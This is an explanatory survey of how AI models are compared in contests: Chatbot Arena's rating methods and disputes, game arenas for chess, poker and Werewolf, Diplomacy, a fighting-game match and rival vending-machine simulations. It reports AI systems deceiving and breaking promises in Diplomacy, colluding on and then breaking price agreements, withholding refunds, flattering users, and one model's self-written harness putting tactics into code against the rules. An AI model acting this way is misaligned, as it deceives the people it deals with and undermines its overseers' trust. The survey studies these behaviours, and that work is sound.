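Minsky's criticism was mostly fair. In the early contests, judges had only a few minutes for their questions, and each entrant chose the topic. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won in 1991 on the topic of "whimsical conversation", where a silly answer or a sudden change of subject seems natural. It also won three of the next four contests. Many entrants used the methods of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that turned people's statements into questions. If someone types "I am worried about my exam", such a program can reply "Why are you worried about your exam?" without any information about exams. The contest rewarded programs that concealed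 their lack of knowledge for a few minutes, and writing jokes for a program was easier than giving it knowledge.

The results were also imprecise. In 2008 the program Elbot fooled three of twelve judges (25%), close to the 30% that people often treat as a pass. With so few judges, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 5% to 57%. At the last contest, in 2019, members of the public judged 17 chatbots, knowing that none was human. Today's fluent chatbots came from research outside the contest.

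### From a question to a rating

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in April 2023, say which of two answers they prefer rather than guess who is human. A visitor types any question, and the site picks two language models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, calling it a tie or rejecting both as bad. Only after the vote does the site reveal which models wrote them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' standards, notes that hiding the names keeps people from judging a model by its reputation.

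*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the votes become a ranking. The organisers discard conversations that mention a model's name or its maker, then fit ratings to the remaining votes with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind Elo ratings. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so the organisers weight the votes to compensate. If one pair is ten times as likely to appear as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much. A model's rank is one more than the number of models that are clearly better, given the uncertainty in the ratings, so several models can share a place.

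By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes in Chatbot Arena. Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with experts' judgments. As in other head-to-head contests, there is no answer key to leak, but voters can only judge what they notice. Someone who asks about tax law because they don't know it will have trouble spotting a wrong answer that reads well.

Most of the conversations were also very short. They averaged 1.3 questions each, and at least 70% ended after one exchange. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model does in long tasks with real consequences. This is an opinion, but the short conversations are consistent with it. Arena has since added separate rankings for longer, multi-step tasks.

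### A company that ranks its customers

In September 2024 the project moved from LMSYS, the research group that had run it until then, to its own site, lmarena.ai (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In 2025 it became a company called LMArena, and in January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena because it had started to rank much more than language models. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

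Investors put $100 million into LMArena in May 2025, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*, and another $150 million the following January. The company raised $200 million more in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

LMArena earns its money from AI laboratories and other businesses, which pay for detailed evaluations of their models, so it publicly ranks its own customers. Its funding announcement (LMArena, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with. By June 2026 the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. When it was founded, it promised to stay neutral and argued that its business depended on people's trust. The need for trust is a real incentive to stay neutral, but large customers also have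 more influence over a company than the volunteers who vote.

The laboratories' payments show that they find the votes useful, but not whether they use them to build better models or to promote existing ones. The site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models before April 2025.

### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, entered the leaderboard in second place. But people had voted on a different version from the one they could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its matches and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

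Surge AI, a company that sells training data, says the customised version answered "what time is it?" with several bullet points, bold text and emojis. Both versions belonged to the same model family, so the 30-place gap between them probably came mostly from the customised version's conversational style.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. They analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models, and identified the owners of anonymous models by asking the models themselves, which is an imperfect method. They counted ten private models from Google over the same three months and none from any university. A company could test many versions and publish only the best score.

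Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They started the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose their stake in the result.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. But it promised that a future policy would explicitly allow companies to test several versions, which suggests that the old one was unclear.

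### The best of 27

Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates that score, even if all the versions are equally good. A measured score is the true score plus an error, which is positive for some versions and negative for others, so a company that picks the highest score tends to pick a version with a large positive error.

Suppose Meta's 27 versions all had a true rating of 1300, and the site measured each with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 points. The chance that a given version scores at least 20 points too high is about 2.3%. But the chance that at least one of the 27 does is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 46%. On average, the highest score is about 1320, which is 20 points above that version's true rating.

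The effect depends on the number of versions and the size of the error:

| Versions tested | Average excess with an error of 10 points | Average excess with an error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

With about 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has an error of roughly 10 points, and halving that error takes four times as many votes. The organisers' own estimate, a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes, fits the table.

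Singh and colleagues gave much larger but inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures come from a simulation in which the versions also differed in true quality. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the organisers object that the simulation mixes luck with real differences, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a leaderboard's job. They are right that the 100-point figure depends on how different the simulated versions were. But the best version here means the one that voters like most, which can be very different from the one a company releases, as happened with Llama 4.

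Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The organisers replied that this was normal statistical noise, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. That is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise.

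More votes after the release reduce this part of the problem. If a model's first 1,000 votes put it 20 points too high and 3,000 new votes are accurate, the combined score is only about 5 points too high. The organisers had previously counted votes from the start of private testing. They promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

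The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* extend such a label to every model that its maker tested anonymously before release. A company that shows a model on Arena before release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. This rule would have applied to Llama 4 if Meta had made the customised model available on Arena first.

Companies can still test several versions, and Arena still gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit companies to perhaps three private versions at a time. Willison was disappointed that the organisers didn't address selective publication in their first reply. He argued that publishing the hidden scores would also help outsiders see how well each company is doing at building useful models.

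### Who gets the questions

Each vote also produces data that can help a company train its next model. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every question visitors send to that model. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, companies whose models run on someone else's computers could ask for a sample of up to 20% of the votes. A company collects more questions when it tests more versions and when the site shows them more often. Singh and colleagues found that one Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in up to 34% of a day's matches, while the models of Reka, a small company, took part in at most 3.3%.

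"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models that anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 models that were also released under fully open-source terms. The organisers objected that open models had received 40.9%, and that the 8.9% figure left out models such as Llama. But the study's two groups of open models together received 38.6%, which is close to the organisers' figure. The organisers say they show the best models more often because visitors enjoy them more.

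To measure what this data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the arena. They then compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions that visitors had asked, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of arena data | Win rate against Llama |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% |
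| 70% | 49.9% |

The researchers describe the difference between the first and last rows as a relative gain of 112%. The organisers replied that a language model had judged these answers, so the experiment can't show a gain of that size on the real leaderboard. The objection is fair, although ArenaHard scores had matched the leaderboard closely before. A company's training data also helps its models with future questions because people repeat questions. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

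The site also retires old models, which can distort the ratings of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models contained only 47. In one of their simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of question but only 20% on another. If the site retires D before the second kind becomes common, B's rating still counts its easy wins over D but not the losses it would have had on the second kind. Visitors' questions do change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

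### Length, formatting and confidence

In August 2024 LMSYS researchers tried to find out how much of a model's rating came from its style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how they added four features to the rating formula: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, they used

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that an answer of 520 tokens counts as hardly longer than one of 500 (0.02), but 40 counts as much longer than 20 (0.33). They then rescaled the four features to make them comparable and fitted the models' strengths and the effects of style at the same time:

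chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + 0.249 × length difference + smaller terms for formatting))

If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one unit on the rescaled measure, the longer answer wins about 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. Formatting has much smaller effects, about 5 points for lists and less for headings and bold text. The corrected ranking uses only the models' strengths, so it estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

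The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The two small models that fell had evidently won many votes with their style. But the researchers point out that they only observed votes and didn't run an experiment. A longer answer may win because it explains each step, in which case the correction takes away points the model deserved. To separate the effect of length from that of content, the site could show some voters an answer and others a padded version that adds no information. Arena still maintained the corrected data in 2026. That year, andreferretti noted in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent Gemini model was missing from the data, and the staff added it.

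The correction can't remove the influence of things it doesn't measure, such as a confident tone. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote had to name a winner, that is less agreement than coin tosses would produce. It also contradicts Chiang and colleagues, who found that voters agreed well with experts. Surge AI sells the work of paid reviewers, which competes with free public votes, so its figure is weak evidence of how often voters get it wrong. Its examples do show that a confident mistake can win. In one, voters preferred an answer that invented something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*.

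In October 2026 Arena added a separate ranking for alignment, which covers false claims of having finished a task, made-up attributions and actions the user didn't authorise. UA.News reports that several OpenAI models led the preliminary version.

### Did training for votes make models worse?

Voters' preference for long or confident answers makes models worse only if companies train or select models for votes and lose something else by doing so. Llama 4 is good evidence that a company tuned a model for votes and that this raised it many places in the ranking. But votes can't show whether the customised version also knew less or made more mistakes than the ordinary one.

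The training experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closer, because they also gave their three models MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The model trained without arena data scored 66.5%, the one with 30% scored 64.4%, and the one with 70% scored 65.9%. If arena data damaged a model's knowledge, the 70% model should have scored lowest, but the 30% model did. The 0.6-point difference between the 70% model and the one without arena data is small enough to be chance on an exam of about 14,000 questions. The experiment shows that a large gain on arena-style questions brought no gain on the exam, but it doesn't show harm. MMLU also doesn't test whether a model admits that it doesn't know something.

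The clearest case of harm from user ratings involved ChatGPT rather than the arena. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably contributed to the problem along with other changes. Arena voters might reward flattery in the same way, especially when they ask about their own work or opinions. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on arena votes and another on experts' judgments of the same answers, then asking both for feedback on essays with obvious mistakes.

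## Language models at chess, poker and Werewolf: Kaggle Game Arena and similar contests

Kaggle Game Arena is a site where language models play games against each other. Google launched it in August 2025 on Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. One reason for the site, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, is that the rules of a game such as chess determine who has won. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, a model wins if a visitor prefers its answer.

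### Knockouts for viewers and a round robin for the ranking

The site opened with a three-day chess exhibition in which eight models played a knockout with expert commentary. OpenAI's o3 won and xAI's Grok 4 came second. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives their estimated human-scale ratings as 1686 and 1395, which is the level of club players. The specialised programs in the Top Chess Engine Championship need a rating of about 3000 to enter.

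The ranking came from a round robin with more than 40 games per pair of models, and viewers saw only a few of the games. Google had announced more than 100 games per pair.

In February 2026 Google added poker and Werewolf, a party game about lying, to Game Arena. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced three days of livestreams with the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and the poker players Nick Schulman, Doug Polk and Liv Boeree. The eight best poker models played a knockout tournament, and the two best chess models, both Google's, played each other.

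The best entrant often loses a knockout. In the poker round robin, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat every rival, winning between 57% and 76% of its matches against each. To win an eight-player knockout, it would need to win three rounds in a row. If each round were a single match of this kind, its chance of winning the knockout would be between 0.57³ and 0.76³, or 19% to 44%.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published the full round-robin results in September 2026. They had chosen 11 models for chess, ten for poker and eight for Werewolf in February. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models by the time the results came out.

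### Chess without a list of legal moves

Each pair of models played 40 games of chess, 20 with each colour. The harness gives the model the position in standard notation and all the moves so far, because some early models had trouble reading the position alone. It doesn't list the legal moves, and after an illegal move the model gets another try but no explanation.

The models differed greatly in how well they kept track of the pieces. Google's two Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 corrections per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. Only about 10–20% of the weaker models' errors came in the first half of a game. One common error was leaving the king in check.

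Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the usual openings. Stockfish rated the players roughly level in the opening, and the gap between them grew in the middle of the game. But starting games from 20 different openings hardly changed the ranking, so the leaders didn't depend on one favourite opening.

Kelly writes that language models play by pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do. The comparison fits the weaker models less well, because they can play an opening correctly and then, twenty moves later, miss that the king is in check, a mistake that a person who knows openings that well rarely makes.

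### How mirrored hands reduce luck

Luck matters much more in poker. The models play two-player Texas hold'em, in which each player gets two private cards and both can use up to five cards on the table. Both start every hand with 200 chips. Before each hand, one player has to bet 1 chip and the other has to bet 2. The 2-chip bet is called the big blind, and the organisers measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands.

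Suppose model A gets two aces and model B gets two kings, and A wins 40 big blinds. Almost anyone would win with A's cards, so the win is weak evidence of skill. The organisers therefore deal the same cards again with the seats swapped. If B wins only 30 big blinds with the aces, A is 10 ahead over the two hands, and that difference comes from how the models played.

In symbols, let s be A's average advantage, c the luck of the cards, and e₁ and e₂ whatever else varies:

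first hand: s + c + e₁

second hand: s − c + e₂

average: s + (e₁ + e₂)/2

Mirrored hands cancel out some, but not all, of the luck of the cards. If that luck accounts for half the variance of an ordinary hand, complete cancellation would make the result from 20,000 mirrored hands as accurate as one from 40,000 ordinary hands. In practice, a model that has just seen its opponent bluff may call with cards it would otherwise fold, so the second version of the hand goes differently from the first.

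Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, in sessions of 100 hands, for a total of 900,000 hands across all pairs. Each model could see the full record of the session so far, including folded cards. Players at a real table keep those cards hidden, so a model could learn its rival's habits more easily here.

At poker, GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of about 7, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2. Gemini folded 44% of the time when it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Folding that often is too cautious in a two-player game, because the opponent usually has weak cards too.

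Playing boldly wasn't enough to win, though. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands in the seat that acts first, and it lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands. It would have lost less by folding every hand immediately, which loses half a big blind in one seat and at most one in the other, or at most 75 per 100 hands.

Counting matches instead of chips would change the ranking. Grok 4 came third in chips but won more than half its matches against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

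### Werewolf scored by role

In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and know each other. The other six form the village, which includes a Seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player from attack. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, and each day the survivors talk and vote on whom to expel. The village wins once both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

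The organisers adjusted the rules of Werewolf using test games in which Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats. Under the usual rules, the village won 73% of the games. The Seer could reveal its role at once, and the Doctor would then protect it every night. The organisers banned the Doctor from protecting itself or choosing the same player twice in a row. They also stopped tied votes from eliminating anyone and rotated the order of speaking and voting. After these changes, the village won 57% of the games. The organisers might have arrived at different rules if they had tested them with another company's model.

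A model's win rate still depends on the roles it gets, so the scoring compares models in the same role. If A wins 40% of its games as a werewolf and B wins 35%, A leads by 5 percentage points in that role. The final rating averages these leads over a mix of opponents and roles, with more weight on roles where the models clearly differ. The opponents in the mix are mainly strong ones, so even the winner, Gemini 3 Pro, has a rating of only +0.10.

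Ordinary Elo ratings rank the eight models in the same order but span only 151 points, compared with 1,325 in chess. Each model shares its wins and losses with its teammates, so it has less influence on the result than in chess. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did worst as the Seer, who has to pass on information without becoming the next victim.

Over all 31,472 games, the models formed no rock-paper-scissors cycles. But random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, so small contests can produce cycles by chance. In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) had 20 models play five board games, with one game per pair in each round robin. They found an average of 8 cycles in chess and 79 to 93 in the other games, and took these as a sign of unstable play. But if 20 players each met once and tossed a coin for every result, they would form about 285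 three-way cycles on average, so cycles based on single games are poor evidence about how anyone plays.

### Three games, three rankings

The three games give very different rankings:

| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12 |
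| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

A good chess result didn't guarantee a good poker result. Among the models that played both games in each pair, the rank correlation was 0.16 between chess and poker, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.62 between chess and Werewolf. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. These numbers are rough because each comparison includes only eight or ten models.

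Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that the games require different skills, but the harnesses also differ. In chess, a model loses the game after four illegal answers. In poker, it checks or folds after two, and in Werewolf, a model that can't give a usable answer skips its turn. A strong but careless model therefore loses much more in chess. Giving every model a list of legal chess moves would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

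Google owns Game Arena and enters its own models. Kelly calls the site "independent", which is hard to accept because staff of Google and its subsidiaries chose the games, wrote the prompts and adjusted the Werewolf rules with Gemini. But they also published Gemini's losses at poker, the harness and the game records, so outsiders can check the results.

### Models that play to win because the prompt tells them to

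Professional poker players helped write the poker prompt, which instructs the model to maximise its expected winnings, start from the strategy that game theory recommends, and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that a model might otherwise reasonably play cautiously to protect its money, or play to entertain. The chess prompt instructs the model to play the strongest move because it might otherwise treat the game as friendly. The Werewolf prompt puts the team's victory above the model's own survival, since a villager may have to sacrifice itself to expose a werewolf.

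The results therefore measure how well a model pursues an aim that someone else has set, which is useful to a company that will also give the model instructions. But they can't show whether a model would try to win if nobody asked it to, and a bluff in this contest is no evidence that the model tends to deceive people. The organisers published no comparison with a prompt that leaves out the aim, so nobody knows how much difference stating the aim makes.

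The poker prompt includes an aim, a recommended method and an instruction to reason in terms such as "pot odds". Even with these instructions, Gemini 3 Pro played cautiously. It may have misjudged its chances, or it may still have been protecting its chips. Researchers could test this by asking it how much calling and folding would each win on average in the same hands. If it correctly rated calling higher but still folded, the problem would be its aim rather than its skill.

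### Agent Island and its juries

In the Agent Island contest, seven models play under anonymous names and compete to avoid elimination. In each of five rounds, every player chooses another for a private conversation, makes a speech to the group and votes to eliminate someone. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a player who survives by betraying others needs their votes to win.

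Murphy rates the models with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two players. A model's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of all seven players in the game. After 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 ranks first with a strength of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 is second with 3.10. Against six models of strength 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.64, or 48%, of its games. It has won 68 of the 152 games it played (45%), compared with the one in seven expected by chance.

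When the finalists came from different companies, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company. The preference was strongest among OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. For Anthropic's it was 3.7 points, small enough to be chance. Since the players were anonymous, jurors may have liked speeches in a style close to their own. Having a neutral model rewrite all the speeches before the vote would test this.

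A company with many entries benefits from this preference because more of the jurors are its own models. The advantage is probably small here. OpenAI had 11 of the 49 models, so a jury of five would include about one of them on average. An extra 15.7 points from that juror is less than a fifth of a vote, which is too little to explain GPT-5.5's lead.

In one published game, a player noticed that two rivals were using the same unusual phrases and accused them of coordinating. One of the two had just said openly that they had agreed on what to vote against. The accuser was eliminated that round with three of the five votes, including those of both rivals, and one of the rivals later won the game. Correctly identifying a secret alliance does little to help a player in this contest if the alliance has enough votes.

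### Newly generated games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses two-player betting games that a program assembles at random from standard parts, rather than famous games. The program rejects any game that is lopsided or has rules that never matter. It kept 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and the researchers chose 50 of those that were as different from one another as possible.

One of the games uses eight cards, from tens to kings. Each player gets three and may be able to peek at one of the opponent's cards. After the betting, the players may have to choose between "Press", "Hold" and "Bluff". A hand is worth the sum of its cards, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for every king. A model can't have memorised a good strategy for this game, though general knowledge of poker should help.

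Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches, and each deal was played twice with the seats swapped. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, came first with an average of 0.72 chips per game above the field. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with 0.63 or 0.64, too close to rank. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.45, and Llama 3.3, an older open model, came last with −2.56.

The researchers calculated perfect play for 27 of the games. The five strongest models tested broke even against it, and GPT-6 Astra made no mistake in 99.1% of its decisions. These games therefore no longer separate the best models, but the program can generate harder ones. The gap between the first and last models was 1.7 times as large on the eight hardest games as on all 50. Part of that increase came from higher stakes, and correcting for them lowers the ratio to 1.35.

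The ranking was also similar outside the 50 games. Its rank correlation was 0.96 with the results of ten new betting games and 0.95 with those of six other games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. This seems to contradict the Game Arena results, where success at chess was almost unrelated to success at poker.

Two differences between the contests probably explain much of it. Shadarevian and colleagues included some much weaker models, and Llama 3.3 ranks below GPT-6 Astra in almost any game. They also used one engine for all the games and listed the legal moves, so the kind of harness didn't change from game to game. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the leaders in these betting games, whereas its predecessor lost money at poker on Game Arena. The newer version may be better at betting, or it may do better in single deals with a list of legal moves.

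Models in all four families that the researchers tested also won more chips when given more thinking time, though the gain was clearly larger than chance only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model gained 0.53 chips per game, about twice the difference between first and sixth place in the ranking.

### Promises and lies in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. No rule enforces promises, so a player can agree to help a neighbour and then attack them.

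In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a specialised program that played Diplomacy against people. Meta had trained it to send messages that matched the moves it planned, but *AI Deception* (2023) describes games in which it misled people. Playing as France, it made a commitment it never intended to keep, and won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) describes a study in which human players lied more than Cicero did and persuaded others more successfully. They also lied to Cicero more often once they recognised it as a program. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said Cicero's real strength was choosing good moves.

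In 2025 the media company Every tested 18 ordinary language models by having them play Diplomacy against each other. Every's *Would your LLM ever lie to you* describes a game in which Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed close to victory. o3 led a coalition to stop Germany, secretly saved Germany from elimination and then won the game itself. In their summary on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, the project's makers claim that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. The makers picked these stories to promote their project and gave no count of how often each model lied.

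In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues report that models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or to attack someone. The models kept promises to defend or to stay neutral more often.

A model can break a promise without having lied, because it may change its plan or make a mistake in its orders. Promises of support are also harder to keep than promises of neutrality, since support in Diplomacy requires an order that exactly matches the partner's move, while a player can stay neutral by doing nothing. This may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of promise.

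*SPIN-Bench* (2025) seems to contradict these figures, but its measure can miss lies. Its researchers had a language model rate 1,864 Diplomacy messages, and it found more than 98% agreed with the sender's stated objectives. A message can agree with a stated objective and still contain a promise that the sender breaks on the next turn. To identify lies, researchers would have to compare each promise with the sender's private reasoning from the same moment. The study is also evidence that a good strategist isn't necessarily a good negotiator, since OpenAI's o1 ended up with less territory when the players were allowed to talk.

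The description of the game also has a large effect on how well a model plays. Earlier researchers could get usable play only from the strongest models or from specially trained ones. *Democratizing Diplomacy* repeatedly revised the text describing the board until a fairly small model, with 24 billion parameters, could reliably finish a game. With a worse description, the same model might have seemed unable to play Diplomacy at all.

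### Who chose the uppercut?

A match in the fighting game Mortal Kombat II in December 2026 led to a dispute over how much a harness may do. Freedom Bunker describes the match, which a YouTube channel staged between Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The game paused five times per second of play and sent both models the same screenshot, with the fighters' positions and health. Each model then had up to 20 seconds to choose its next button presses.

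Before the match, each model wrote its own harness, a program that described the fight to it and turned its choices into button presses. The rules allowed the programs to report facts, but "the model alone chooses the moves". After two practice games, GPT-6.2 Astra worked on its program for about 20 minutes and Claude for about twice as long. Claude found that one of its punches had never worked because the fighter has to crouch for seven frames before throwing it.

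Claude had also added a tip to its program. Whenever its fighter had speared the opponent and pulled him close, the program prompted Claude to "walk forward 3 frames, then uppercut". A referee program run by ChatGPT objected that the code was choosing tactics, and Claude's own referee agreed. The channel's owner cancelled the game in progress, replaced the tips with facts and started again. Claude then won all six games, by 12 rounds to 4.

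Even the corrected program could influence the choice of move. It reported that the spear had hit and that the opponent was dizzy and within reach, from which anyone who knows the game would conclude that it is time to attack. A program that selects such facts at the right moment is in effect giving advice. A stricter rule would give both models the same description, written by someone else. That would remove the advantage of a well-written program, which may well have decided this match.

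Two equal players would produce a 6–0 result about 3% of the time if each game were a coin toss. But the same two programs played all six games, so the match compared one program written by each model. GPT-6.2 Astra might have written a better one on a second attempt. A month earlier, GPT-6.1 Sol agents had beaten Claude Opus 5.5 agents by six rounds to three in a Minecraft game.

### How much viewers can learn from a few games

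The poker results make it possible to estimate how little a short broadcast can show. GPT-5.2's result had a margin of error of about 7 big blinds after 180,000 hands. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so dividing the number of hands by 100 makes it ten times as large:

| Mirrored hands | Approximate margin of error (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±297 |
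| 1,000 | ±94 |
| 20,000 | ±21 |
| 180,000 | ±7 |

GPT-5.2's average win of 46.6 would be smaller than the margin of error in a 1,000-hand match. PokerBattle, an online tournament between nine language models in 2025, had about 3,800 hands per model. Even with mirrored hands, that many hands would leave a margin of error of almost 50.

Very large differences show up in fewer games. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (June 2026) put eleven language models into a simulated fight in which the last survivor wins. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of the 30 games, or 43%. Its true win rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 63%, but chance would give 9%, so it was clearly better than the average entrant. Three models never won, but they may still have been close to average, because a model with a 9% chance of winning each game would lose all 30 about 6% of the time.

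Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept telling the others where it was and inviting them to team up, a poor strategy in such a game. Liang, who works for OpenRouter, which sells access to models, argues that people would still prefer this model for most real jobs. The game can't settle that question, but it shows that ranking models by survival penalises openness.

A single game can prove that something is possible, such as a language model betraying an ally and winning, but not how often it happens. Frequency is especially hard to judge when viewers see only the highlights. Kelly promised viewers highlights from the best Werewolf models, and Every retold its most dramatic game of Diplomacy, so the audience probably saw more clever play and more betrayal than an average game contains.

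## Language models competing for customers and profit

The rules of chess and poker exclude most ways of cheating, but business has fewer such rules. A seller can earn money by buying well and pricing sensibly, but also by lying to suppliers, fixing prices with rivals or not refunding customers for faulty goods.

### Rival vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, several language models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, and the final bank balance decides the winner. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, adapted it from a single-player test. In that test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages stock, prices and daily fees, and bargains with suppliers who may try to take advantage of it. In the Arena, the models can also email one another. A slide from Andon Labs, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), lists both versions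 at 2,000 turns and the other tests at 175 or fewer.

Models have improved quickly at this work. Futurism recalls an earlier experiment in which an AI agent ran a real kiosk in a newspaper's offices with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. By July 2026 all three models in Andon Labs' latest published Arena runs made a profit. The balances come from TechFeed and the refunds from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*:

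| Model | Final balance (approximate) | Agreements with rivals it broke | Refunds over six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7,400 | 2 | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7,000 | 11 | $8.54 |
| Kimi K3 | $3,200 | 1 | – |

A $400 gap over six runs is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at running a shop. Kimi K3's deficit is much larger, and part of it may come from trusting the other models.

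Most of the agreements were about prices. In one, described by TechCrunch and quoted in Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The cut lowered its profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64. If every customer chose the cheapest machine, Sol would sell three times as many bottles as under an equal split, at least until the others responded. The temptation is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, but with three players.

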